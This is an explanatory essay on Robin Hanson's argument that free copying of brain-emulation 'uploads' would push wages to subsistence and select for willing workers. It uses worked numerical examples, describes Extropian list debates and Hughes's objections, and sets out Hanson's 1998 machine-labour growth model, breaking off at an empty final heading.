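# Malthusian upload economies and the dispute over whether they would hold anything of value

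## What uploads are, and why Malthus's argument would apply to them

An upload is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. A Malthusian economy is one in which population grows fast enough to push income per head down to subsistence, a process the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus described in 1798. In a Malthusian upload economy, uploads do most of the work and multiply as long as another copy can earn what it costs to run, and the growing number of workers drives pay down to that cost. No such economy exists. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out how one might arise. People who accept much of his economics still disagree about whether such a world would hold anything of value.

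### Uploading

Hanson's article outlines the procedure. Researchers would first learn what internal states small pieces of brain tissue (synapses, single cells or clusters of cells) can have, and how signals from neighbouring pieces change those states. They would then take apart one person's brain and record the state and connections of every piece. A computer running models of all the pieces together, with some kind of eyes and hands attached, should respond to the world much as the original person would have. Hanson likened this to porting software to a new machine. A programmer who knows the programming language can port a program without knowing how it works, and somebody could likewise upload a lawyer without a theory of legal reasoning or intelligence.

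The scan would probably destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers now map a brain's wiring by fixing the dead tissue chemically, cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and imaging them with an electron microscope. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagined a gentler method, in which a robot surgeon models the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and the model. Once the patient can feel no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down a layer. Either method would produce a program, and Moravec recognised that its owner could copy it into similar machines, turning one thinking person into two or more.

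Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the inner causes of behaviour, and call a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Hanson's uploads are emulations. Nobody has made one of a human being, and by 2025 the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse was about one cubic millimetre. Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the brain in November 2026, but according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it will learn from scans of roughly 100 people's brain activity. Such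 scans are much too coarse for an emulation.

### Malthus's mechanism

Malthus argued that population, if nothing checks it, doubles about every twenty-five years, while food production grows at best by a fixed amount in the same time. He took Britain as his example, with about seven million people and just enough food for them. He assumed that every twenty-five years farmers could raise annual output by the size of that original harvest, though he thought this far too optimistic. After fifty years there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million.

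Later economists dropped Malthus's two ratios but kept the feedback between population and living standards. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark derives it from three assumptions: births rise when people are better off, deaths fall when people are better off, and living standards fall as population grows. The third rests on diminishing returns. One farmer alone on fifty acres will graze cattle. With a second worker the farm can keep dairy cows, with more it can grow grain, and with many more it can be tended like a garden. Each added worker raises output, but by less than the one before, because the amount of land is fixed.

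A made-up valley shows how the assumptions work together. Suppose the harvest, in loads of grain, is 20 times the square root of the number of people, and births equal deaths when each person gets exactly one load. Later, a better plough doubles every harvest.

| Stage | People | Harvest | Grain per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers arrive | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Population grows | 225 | 300 | 1.33 |
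| Births equal deaths | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |
| Better plough | 400 | 800 | 2.00 |
| Population grows | 900 | 1,200 | 1.33 |
| Births equal deaths | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1.00 |

The plough makes the valley rich for a few generations, but then the population grows from 400 to 1,600 and people live exactly as they did before. In Clark's phrase, technical advance before 1800 "produced people, not wealth". The process also works in reverse. Clark finds that after repeated plagues halved England's population, the survivors' living standards roughly doubled. The economist Bryan Caplan accepts this finding in *Malthusian Myopia*, though he otherwise criticizes the model there.

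Economists call the income at which births equal deaths the subsistence income, though it can be far above what people need to survive. Late marriage and disease both raise it, because they make births and deaths balance at a smaller population. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so incomes were by definition at subsistence both times. An unskilled farm labourer's daily wage was worth about eighteen pounds of wheat around 1400 and nine around 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept the labourer alive and fit for work.

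For an upload, the subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping it running and productive, mainly hardware, energy and cooling. This wage, too, is a level of income and doesn't measure happiness.

Historians dispute how closely real societies followed the model. Angus Maddison estimated that income per head in western Europe more than doubled between AD 1 and 1820. Clark rejects such estimates as inconsistent with Malthusian logic, and Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, complains that this is at times "more evangelical than empirical". The complaint is fair, since one cannot use a model to throw out the data that would test it. But the argument about uploads requires only the feedback between income and population, and a population that can grow faster than output. It doesn't depend on Clark's account of all history before 1800.

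### How rich countries escaped

Over the last two centuries, output in the industrial countries has grown faster than population. Clark dates the start of sustained wage gains in England to the 1820s; before then, technology improved so slowly that population always had time to catch up. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per head rises by about 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years.

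Biology prevents human populations from growing much faster than 5% a year, even with very few deaths, because the highest birth rates on record are 50 to 60 per thousand people a year. Rich countries grow far more slowly because their birth rates fell as incomes rose, contrary to the first of Clark's assumptions. Probably the best general reply to Malthus is that more people may also produce more inventions. Hanson, citing the economist Julian Simon, accepted that knowledge seems to grow faster when the population is larger.

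Hanson was not sure the escape would last even for ordinary humans, since a few centuries is only about a dozen generations. If some families want many children and pass that wish on, their descendants will eventually outnumber everyone else's. He pointed to the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. This process is called selection. Those whose traits lead to more descendants (or, for uploads, more copies) become a larger share of the population. Selection is slow in humans, and the economy has so far changed too fast for it to keep up.

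### What copying changes

A human worker needs close to two decades of food, care and schooling before earning much. A copy of an adult upload starts as an adult with the original's training, so a copied contract lawyer can start work at once, and the legal education only has to be paid for once, however many copies are made.

People's limited desire for children also slows population growth, though less obviously. Most parents want only a few, and even a mother who wants as many as possible cannot have many more than a dozen, so people who want large families can only slowly outnumber the rest. A single upload could have a million copies, so the population could grow quickly even if most uploads disliked the idea of being copied, as long as a few capable ones did not. Copies could also be made for profit, without any affection for them, because a copy that earns more than it costs will repay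 whoever paid for it. Hanson thought it hard to predict whether uploads would value copies more or less than people value children.

Without those limits, the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them, as long as somebody paid and the law allowed it. Suppose output grew by 10% a year, far faster than in any rich country today, and the number of uploads grew by 50% a year. After five years, there would be 1.6 times as much output and 7.6 times as many uploads, so income per upload would be about a fifth of what it was.

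Clark's third assumption must still hold, though. Each extra mind must add less to output than the last because something else, such as land, energy or machinery, multiplies more slowly than minds do. If all these inputs could multiply as quickly, pay would not have to fall. Uploads would also have ideas, so invention would speed up as they were copied. Whether it could keep up depends on how fast each process runs, and copying can be very fast.

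### Income, quality of life and total value

Malthus's mechanism implies only that income per mind falls. It takes a further argument to show that these minds live badly, and another to show that their world is therefore a bad one.

Income is an imperfect guide to quality of life even among humans. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) remarked that in a good climate, a hunter-gatherer can get several days' food from an afternoon of fishing or picking berries, and spend the rest of the time on children, company and sleep. Clark holds that the average person in the farming societies of 1800 was, if anything, materially worse off than hunter-gatherers. Among uploads, quality of life could diverge further from income, for better or worse. Simulated surroundings might cost little, and Hanson noted that uploads could relax in any they wanted. He also noted that somebody could torture an upload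 without leaving physical evidence.

The total value of a world also depends on how many lives there are and how one adds them up. Suppose lives in the valley could be scored, with zero for a life no better than none at all. A hundred people at 10 would total 1,000, while 400 people at 6 would total 2,400, so the crowded valley is better if one judges by the sum but worse if one judges by the average. If crowding pushed all 400 lives down to −1, the sum would be −400, and each new arrival would lower it further. Some people think value also lies in variety, knowledge or art, in which case a million nearly identical lives may be worth less than the sum of their scores. None of these figures measures total wealth, which doubled in the valley while income per head halved.

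### What selection could remove

Fast copying would also change what the minds are like. A mind that turns down long hours or low pay will have fewer copies than an equally able one that accepts them, so unwillingness to work would probably disappear. But leisure could survive among eager workers if rest made them more productive, and it could also vanish while every worker still longed for it.

Losing consciousness would differ from losing leisure because it would rule out all joy and misery, however busy the world was. A world without leisure could still contain a good deal of either.

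An employer can measure a worker's output and rest, but nobody can directly observe whether it feels anything. Hanson conceded that some people would doubt an upload's feelings, and answered only that it must act as if it had them, since it acts like the original brain. So if a faithful model of a brain is conscious, its copies should be too, and competition could remove consciousness only by favouring minds that had changed more deeply.

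Moravec had already described changes that deep in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), where he imagined uploaded humans who must earn their memory space and computing time in a market full of purpose-built AIs. The humans are at a disadvantage because they also have to run a simulated body and the mental machinery for interpreting what it senses. To cut costs, they drop the body simulation, then gradually replace their inner mental processes with programs bought from the AIs, until nothing human remains. Moravec thought such a mind might have a wonderful clarity, and he did not suggest that it would be unconscious.

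### The Extropians

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, was cheerful about all this. *The Age of Robots* forecasts machines with general human competence by 2030–2040, and he called them humanity's "worthy successor". He expected that even minds that redesigned themselves would eventually be subject to Darwinian selection, because they could foresee the results of their choices only poorly.

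The Extropians were among the people who took such forecasts seriously. They were a mostly American and strongly libertarian circle who wanted technology to abolish ageing, death and most other limits. Their president, Max More (1997), dated their magazine *Extropy* to 1988 and their e-mail list to 1991 in *Extropy Institute information*. McClellan (1995), who profiled the movement for the Observer in *The Tomorrow People*, described the list as their real meeting place and estimated that the movement had about 360 paying members, with another 500 people on the list. One member, who called himself Jay Prime Positive, told McClellan that he looked forward to having several bodies and several copies of himself.

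*Extropy* published Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* in 1993 and Hanson's article in 1994. Hanson thanked Moravec, Jay Prime Positive and many others for their comments, and said that much of the earlier discussion had taken place on the list. He continued to think much like Moravec. In a message to the list, *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson (2000) praised a passage in which Moravec argued that long-term survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing". But they differed on the order of events. Moravec's uploads have to compete with machines built for cyberspace, while Hanson's arrive before anyone knows how to build a machine as intelligent as a person.

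## 1994: Hanson's argument that free copying lowers wages and favours willing workers

In *Down and Out in Nanoland* (1990), a message to an internet newsgroup, Hanson argued that uploads could multiply faster than wealth until most of them lived near the edge of poverty, and he asked readers where the argument went wrong. Three years later, during the Christmas break of his first year of graduate school in economics, he used simple economic theory to rework the idea into *If Uploads Come First*. He recalled this in Hanson and Hughes (2006), an edited e-mail debate with the bioethicist James Hughes.

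### Why uploads have to come first

Hanson had worked in AI research for nine years and suspected that designing an intelligent mind from scratch was one of the hardest problems in design, though he acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers as powerful as a brain could exist well before anyone could write software as capable as a brain. Copying the software from a person's brain would avoid the need to design it.

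Hanson also assumes that human labour will stay valuable until then. Computers could outdo people at many tasks, as long as losing a large fraction of human workers would still mean losing a large fraction of output. People would then keep working even if they were very rich by today's standards, and most wealth would still consist of the ability to earn wages. Loyal human-level AIs would change that. Hanson compared having them to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

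Where labour was still scarce, an upload that could do a job would be very valuable to whoever had paid for the scan, so Hanson expected a sudden change, which he called a dawn, once investors began to fund uploads. He also concluded that uploads would have ordinary human motives and abilities, because people who could copy a brain without understanding it could not redesign it. He stopped his forecast when somebody builds competitive AI or learns enough about the brain to merge copies or split off parts of minds.

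### The contract lawyer

Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, her possessions and her spouse, while the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thought she might reasonably agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, meaning better than never having existed. Whether its life met that standard would depend on whether it could earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living.

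The copy could even start life in debt. Suppose the lawyer would find life worth living on 18 a year, and a lender wants 12 a year for the computer the copy will run on. She would agree to be copied if she expected the copy to earn at least 30 a year. She may enjoy the copy's company or dislike the added competition, which would lower or raise this figure, but there is still some expected wage above which she would agree.

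Once the copy exists, it has the same reasons as the original to accept the next offer. The two of them, then four, will keep accepting until the wage falls to their minimum. This will happen even if most other lawyers find the idea repellent, because copies of one upload who will work for very little can fill every job in the trade. In an ordinary labour market, a person who will work for very little can fill only one job, so employers have to pay more to attract everyone else.

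In an invented example, 100 lawyers each earn a wage of 100. Their offices, software and other equipment stay the same as the number of lawyers changes. The wage is proportional to the number of lawyers to the power −0.75, so doubling their number cuts it by about 40%. If each lawyer earns what the last one hired adds to output, total output is proportional to the number of lawyers to the power 0.25. Lawyers receive a quarter of that output, and the owners of everything else receive the rest.

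| Stage | Wage | Lawyers | Output | Paid to lawyers | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before uploads | 100 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| An upload accepts 30 | 30 | 498 | 59,750 | 14,940 | 44,810 |
| A rival accepts 20 | 20 | 855 | 68,400 | 17,100 | 51,300 |

When the first lawyer copies herself freely, the number of lawyers grows about fivefold and output rises by about half, while each lawyer's pay falls by 70%, to 30. If a rival who will accept 20 then copies herself too, the first lawyer's copies stop working once the wage drops below 30. The trade ends up with about 8.5 times as many lawyers as it began with, all of them copies of the rival. Hanson concluded that, in general, the wage in a trade should quickly fall to near the lowest that any one such upload will accept, and that a large fraction of the workers should be copies of that upload.

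This depends on competition. Hanson specified in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. He also expected some copy clans (each made up of all the copies descended from one original person) to control prices by centralising their decisions about copying. If the first lawyer's clan had a monopoly on legal work, for example, it would maximise its income above the minimum by setting a wage of 120, which is more than lawyers earned before uploads existed. The wage would fall below 120 only because of the threat that someone else would fill the jobs.

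Training costs could also hold wages up. Software companies charge more for a program than it costs to make one more copy, to recover the cost of writing it. Hanson thought clans might likewise charge more for a trained worker than the worker costs to run.

### From one trade to the whole economy

If no upload knew a trade, some would learn it. A copy could borrow the cost of its training, and the loan would make sense as long as the wage covered the copy's minimum and the repayments. Hanson expected uploads to enter most trades this way, though at different speeds. Early uploads would have poor bodies or none, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Members of a large clan might think too much alike for creative work, but their similarity could help in contract law, because a client who had dealt with one would know what to expect from the others.

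Computers could also run a mind faster than a brain does, but Hanson doubted that this would be profitable at first. People learn most jobs by working with others, and uploads would at first work with humans, at human speed. Later, communities of uploads could agree on a faster pace. Hanson imagined some of them in bodies about 7 mm tall, moving and thinking roughly 260 times as fast as people do, with billions of them in one high-rise building. If they could also build up wealth that much faster, interest rates would rise correspondingly, and slower people would have a strong incentive to save.

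The first reactions on the Extropians' e-mail list are hard to recover, because the list was private and, as Harvey Newstrom recalled in 1999, nobody archived its early messages. By 1997 Anders Sandberg, a regular on the list, had pointed a newcomer to Hanson's essay as the place where Hanson had already worked out the upload economy. Most of the surviving objections date from 1999 and 2000.

One subscriber, Robert Bradbury, asked what good 15,000 copies of one accountant would do him when he wanted workers who learned new skills faster than humans. Hanson answered that wherever humans earn a lot, a copy only has to be as good as a human to earn as much. Campaigns for services from "real" people would not deter an employer who could hire a person for $50,000 a year or an upload for $500. This is a good reply about the first few thousand accountants, but it doesn't address what the fifteen-thousandth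 would earn, though Hanson did predict that pay would fall for latecomers.

Another subscriber complained that Hanson had considered only the supply of labour and ignored the demand for work that uploads would create by spending their wages. Hanson replied that including this effect gives the same result, and referred him to a formal growth model, which he had announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). A third, xgl, reasoned that if each additional mind produces more than it consumes, people must on average become wealthier, so any fall in wages would be temporary. The invented law trade shows why this doesn't follow. Each lawyer from the 101st to the 498th adds at least the 30 she needs to live on, yet output per lawyer falls from 400 to 120, and the surplus goes to the owners.

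In an exchange with Sandberg, who expected less demand for copies, Hanson estimated that the economy had doubled about every 900 years for many thousands of years, and about every 15 years in the last few centuries. He predicted a return to Malthusian conditions because the number of uploads could grow faster than even an economy that doubled every year.

### Why the most willing would become typical

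Hanson identified two limits at which wages might stop falling. At the values limit, almost no capable and versatile upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. Wages would reach this limit first if people kept their present values. The subsistence limit is lower. An upload at that limit cannot reduce its living costs and keep its job, because it would then produce so much less that its pay would not cover even the reduced costs.

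Hanson conceded that few people who would make productive uploads would now be willing to work at subsistence. But he expected values to change, and the law trade example shows how the typical attitude can change without anyone changing their mind. The lowest acceptable wage fell from 30 to 20 because one clan replaced another. Hanson thought that copies of the few most willing early uploads would soon make up most of the population. After that, further change would have to wait for individuals to change, as their values drifted with age or they adjusted to extreme circumstances.

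Lenders could speed up this change further. To be repaid, they would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", without waiting for the others to fail in the market. They might also try to alter copies' values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restoring the copies to the same starting point before each new attempt. Hanson said he did not advocate such experiments, but that someone somewhere would probably run them if they worked. He hoped people already differ enough to make them unnecessary.

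Another of Hanson's forecasts is in tension with this one. He thought that if scanning were very expensive, or if hardware were so cheap that even the first uploads ran very fast, early uploads might gain such a lead in experience that copies of a few dozen people filled almost every kind of job. The population's character would then depend partly on who was scanned first. In the law trade, however, a small head start wouldn't protect the first lawyer for long. The rival's copies could take all 498 jobs by charging just under 30, and each would earn nearly 10 above her own minimum, or almost 5,000 a year between them. The rival's backers would profit if the scan and the training cost less than that. To keep her out, the first lawyer's copies would have to be considerably better at the work.

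### The model behind the selection argument

To support the claim that selection can shape values in this way, Hanson cited an economic model of human evolution. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, assume that natural selection acts on people's preferences and that population size depends on how people live. They study what economists call a golden age, a state of steady growth in which the economy's main proportions stay constant. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness their resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

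Fitness here means success in leaving descendants. For generations that do not overlap, the anthropologist Alan Rogers defines it in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) as the expected number of offspring of an individual with given genes.

The best-known result of Hansson and Stuart's model is that selection leads people to save at the golden rule rate, which Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, describes as the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. If people save nothing, later generations have few tools and little other capital to work with. If they save nearly everything, they live badly and spend most of their effort maintaining the capital they have built up. The golden rule rate lies between these extremes. People who save at this rate act as if the wellbeing of each later generation counted as much as their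 own.

They also find that the preferences selection favours depend on the environment. According to Collins, harsh environments in their model favour people who like to work and save, and lead to a sparse population with a lot of capital per person. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect maximum crowding or minimum capital, but it does give Hanson a reason to think that selection can shape how much people want to work.

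Some of the model's assumptions suit uploads better than humans. Rogers points out that the model leaves out sexual reproduction, which is a drastic simplification for people but correct for copies. He also warns that models of natural selection predict less well where people pass on preferences through culture, though he thinks the loss of accuracy may be small. It should be smaller still for uploads, since a copy starts with everything its original has learned and inherited.

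The model is a weaker guide to timing because it describes an equilibrium. Hanson had to argue separately, from the speed of copying, that uploads would get near one before the economy changed again. The evidence from human behaviour is also inconclusive. Collins notes that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule would require, while saving in Asian countries is somewhat closer to it. This could be evidence against the model, or it could mean, as Hanson thought, that human evolution is too slow to have caught up with modern economies.

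### What selection would favour

Hanson expected selection over many generations of copying to favour values that give a lineage the highest long-run financial return, since money buys copies directly. He therefore did not predict that uploads would become as numerous or as poor as possible. A clan's share of total wealth will shrink if it is reluctant to copy itself, because it will pass up profitable copies. If it copies itself wildly because it likes the idea of being numerous, it will grow quickly at first and then fall behind, having spent money on copies that do not earn it back.

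Hanson used the word "frill" for spending that doesn't raise long-run productivity enough to pay for itself. He expected frills to disappear, though this could take a while if the differences between clans are small. Suppose two clans start equally rich. One grows by 10% a year, and the other by 8% because it spends the difference on pleasures that bring in nothing. After 50 years the frugal clan is 2.5 times as rich as the other, and after 200 years about 39 times as rich. The pleasure-loving clan is by then far richer than when it started, but it has become a small part of the economy.

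Hanson counted leisure, along with new copies and new skills, among the investments a lineage could make, so some rest could be profitable, but he did not estimate how much. He also specified that the low wages in his argument are per unit of work, not per hour, so an upload who worked quickly could undercut its rivals and still have time off. The argument therefore rules out unprofitable rest but leaves open whether uploads would work half the day or nearly all of it.

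Hanson expected attitudes to death to change more. A clan might fund a venture in which each copy costs 10 and has a one in ten chance of earning 200. On average, nine out of ten copies would run out of money and lose their hardware, but the clan would double its investment. People who regard the loss of each copy as a death would probably refuse. Others might compare it to being too drunk to remember a party, since they lose only what has happened since the last copy was made. Hanson expected selection to favour the second group.

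In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson summarised work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual selection favours investors with the greatest possible patience and a logarithmic utility of wealth. For such an investor, doubling a fortune is exactly as good as halving it is bad, and no gain justifies even a small risk of losing everything. So a successful clan could readily sacrifice individual copies while being very careful about risks to all of them at once.

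The desire for children would perhaps be the hardest to remove. At first, nobody would be able to create a baby's brain on a computer, or upload a child and model how its brain should develop. Even if this became possible, Hanson thought children would usually be a poor investment, because adult uploads could supply new perspectives more cheaply. In Hanson and Hughes, he said his scenario might contain almost no children. He said it might also contain far more men than women, because investors would copy people at the extremes of achievement, which he believed men dominate.

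### What Hanson advised

Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. He measured wealth as the market value of everything, including land, company shares and people's ability to earn. The law trade shows how people who never upload could gain. If the 100 original lawyers stop working, they lose 10,000 a year between them, while the owners of everything else gain 14,810. If the lawyers are also the owners, their combined income rises from 40,000 to 44,810 and they no longer have to work.

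Most people's wealth is mainly their ability to work, so they would have to prepare for lower wages. Hanson advised readers to put money into mutual funds and property, and to look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages. He advised those who could not do so to save more. He noted that the same preparations would suit a world in which AI came first. He recognized that many people would not follow this advice and might later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

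Hanson thought that if politicians had to act, they should tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers, rather than ban either. A ban without international agreement would only move the technology to another country. Computers would also keep getting cheaper during any delay, so uploads could run faster and multiply sooner once they arrived. That would make the transition more sudden and give the first uploads a greater advantage. But he noted that, on a per-copy basis, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

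Hanson warned against treating uploads as property or taxing them especially heavily, largely to prevent violence. He observed that short people do not rise up one night and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves have often rebelled. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and use the same banks and markets. A subscriber to the Extropians' list argued in 2000 that corporations would find uploads much less profitable if the law treated them as people. But a lender can profit from a free worker who repays a loan, and Hanson's example of the lawyer requires only that.

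### Whether choosing many copies makes poverty acceptable

Uploads in the most heavily copied clans would each have little wealth, but Hanson wrote that this "would not be a bad thing from their point of view". They would have chosen many poorer copies over a single richer one, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

Hal Finney questioned this on the Extropians' list in July 2000. Every upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. Each might still be willing to make one or two more copies, because others would bear most of the resulting fall in wages. Rational choices by each upload could then lead to an outcome that none of them wanted.

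The same day, Hanson replied that economists had long since dealt with this problem. A better product hurts its maker's competitors, but in a competitive market the buyers gain at least as much, so there is no net loss. Economists call such a side effect a pecuniary externality, because it works only through prices. In his view, having more children likewise increases competition for work but is still a net benefit, unless the goal is to maximise income per head. He added that some redistribution would leave every creature better off than if uploads were not allowed.

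Hanson was right that copying would bring a net gain, and Finney was right to fear that it would leave the lawyers with no more than they need. Suppose the law trade has 100 lawyers, all already uploads, who each need 30 a year and earn 100. Together they have 7,000 a year more than they need. One more copy would earn about 69 above its minimum, but it would lower everybody else's wage by about 0.74, or 74 in total. The lawyers as a group would be slightly worse off, though whoever made the copy would hardly notice. By the time there are 498 lawyers, the whole surplus is gone, while the owners have gained 14,810 a year, more than twice the surplus the lawyers lost.

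The owners could compensate the lawyers and still gain. But in a step-by-step version of his argument two days later, Hanson acknowledged that people usually don't arrange such transfers. He suggested that individuals could protect themselves by diversifying their investments. This would help people who start with assets, but not a copy that starts in debt and has nothing to invest.

The comparison with parents is also imperfect, though one difference strengthens Hanson's case. The lawyer and her copy have the same mind at the moment of copying, so she knows far better than any parent what the new person will want. But she keeps the job and the spouse, and she has accepted a hard life on behalf of somebody who will soon be a different person.

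A further difficulty is that selection favours people who say yes, whatever their reason. One lawyer may agree because she would be happy on 20 a year, and another because she is too optimistic about such a life or terrified of not existing. If they work equally well, their clans will grow equally fast. The agreement of the people who fill such a world is therefore weaker evidence about their lives than agreement from people picked at random would be. It is weaker still if lenders chose them for their pliable values or used drugs to change those values. Hanson also recognised that thieves might steal a single copy and torture millions of duplicates into working without their agreement.

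In his 1990 message, Hanson described poor uploads as people who must accept alien and harsh working conditions and spend most of their time managing their money, for fear of going bankrupt and being erased. Many would die anyway. By 1994 he had an argument that the survivors would be people who valued life despite these conditions. To conclude that their lives are good, one must also believe that they judge their lives correctly.

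### Hughes and the case for limiting copies

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson protested, in Hanson and Hughes, that he had been making a forecast. Economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first, because it is simplest, and then ask how policies would change it. This is a fair defence of his account of wages and selection, but it is less convincing for the article as a whole, whose abstract recommends accepting uploads over delaying them.

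Hughes thought laws could change what selection rewards. They might limit everyone to 50 hours of work a week, or require uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on something other than paid work. He favoured a guaranteed basic income and was willing to restrict copying. Hanson answered that wages could stay far above the cost of making an upload only if the great majority of possible uploads never existed. In the law trade, keeping the wage at 100 would mean having 100 lawyers instead of 498.

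They really disagreed about whether the missing 398 are a loss. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so nobody wrongs a possible person by not creating them. Hanson thought it is good to create somebody whose life is worth living, so preventing vast numbers of uploads must count against a policy of high wages, though other considerations might outweigh it. Hughes asked whether this committed Hanson to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population of less happy people can be better than a smaller, happier one because its total happiness is greater. Hanson replied that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

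They also disagreed about redistribution. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor, and Hanson asked who the poor would be. The poorest individuals would be members of the most copied clans, but those clans might be among the richest as groups because they would have the most copies. Ordinary humans would have much higher incomes than uploads but would also need far more to live on. Hanson leaned towards counting each copy separately, because copies would soon diverge, but he thought nobody should be very confident about it.

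Any legal wage would also have to be enforceable. Hanson imagined an upload called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers in a world where running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would not complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload. Hanson guessed that regulation could not raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. He gave no calculation for this, but the temptation to cheat does grow with the gap between the legal wage and the cost of a copy. Hughes agreed that enforcement would require global governance, and hoped that cheaper surveillance would make it affordable.

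## 1998: a growth model in which output grows ten times faster and wages fall

Hanson's 1994 article reasoned from one contract lawyer to a whole economy without a formal model. On 30 September 1998, he told the Extropians' list that he had finally done the formal analysis. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds machines that can do a person's job to a standard growth model. The resulting model treats uploads and AIs alike. With numbers Hanson considered conservative, output grows ten times as fast as before, while wages halve every two years.

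### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs to production are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can take the other's place. Carriages complemented horses, but cars later replaced horses. Economists have known since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about machinery, that machines able to replace people could greatly affect wages. Yet machines have mostly complemented human labour so far, and wages have risen. Hanson wanted a model that fits this history and allows machines to replace people later.

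He began with a common formula for output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is the economy's yearly output and A is its general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories and roads to education. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson used α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. The inputs are complements, meaning that more of any one makes the others more productive, because the formula multiplies them together. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70%.

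Machine workers enter the formula through labour:

L = H + U

H is human labour, and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace humans. The model adds the two together, so a machine worker can take a human's place in any job. Computers appear twice in the model, as tools in M and as workers in U.

In a competitive market, employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, which here is αY/L. Without machine workers, the wage is a fixed fraction of output per person and rises with it.

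### When investors start to build machine workers

At first, machine workers cost too much. Let P be the price of the hardware for one of them, I the interest rate, and c the rate at which computers get cheaper. A machine worker has to earn (I + c) × P a year to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as cheaper hardware appears. If computer prices halve every two years, c is about 35%. At an interest rate of 5%, a machine worker that costs $100,000 must earn about $40,000 a year, $35,000 of it to cover the lost value. Investors don't start building machine workers until falling hardware prices or rising wages bring the human wage up to the amount a machine worker must earn.

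From then on, competition holds the wage at (I + c) × P. If it were higher, investors would build more machine workers, and the extra labour would bring it down. Hanson assumed that interest rates and the rate of price decline stay constant during steady growth, so the wage falls as fast as the price of computers, by half every two years.

### From 4.3% to 45% a year

Before machine workers arrive, the model's growth rate is

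g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology and h is the growth of the human population. Hanson set a at 1% and h at 1.5% a year. The top line then comes to 1% from general technology, 0.38% from population and 0.69% from cheaper computers, or 2.07% in all. Dividing by 0.48 gives 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The division allows for reinvestment: growth pays for more capital and computers, which lead to further growth.

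Once machines do nearly all the work, human population drops out of the formula, and labour's exponent of 0.25 is added to that of computers, raising it from 0.02 to 0.27. The numerator becomes 1% plus 0.27 times 35%, or about 10.4%. The denominator falls to 0.23, because reinvested output can now buy labour as well as tools. Growth is therefore 45% a year, so output doubles about every 18 months. Cheaper computers contribute a factor of about five to the increase, and stronger reinvestment contributes a factor of about two.

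The number of machine workers grows faster still. Since the wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker, and it falls by 35% a year while output grows by 45%, the number of workers must grow by 80% a year. It doubles in about ten months. (All these are continuously compounded rates; 45% comes to 57% over a full year.)

The table starts when machines already do almost all the work and sets every quantity to 1 at that point. The last column assumes that humans as a group keep a constant fraction of output.

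| Years later | Output | Machine workers | Wage | Income per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 24 | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 90 | 2,890 | 0.03 | 78 |

The tenfold jump in growth is sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by 20%, and lowered general technology growth so that the economy before machine workers grew about as fast as in the first example, the economy's doubling time with machine workers dropped below six months. The raised exponents sum to 0.92, and the feedback from reinvestment grows without limit as the sum approaches 1. The fall in wages is less sensitive, because wages follow computer prices whatever the exponents are, as long as interest rates stay constant.

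### Rich owners and poor workers

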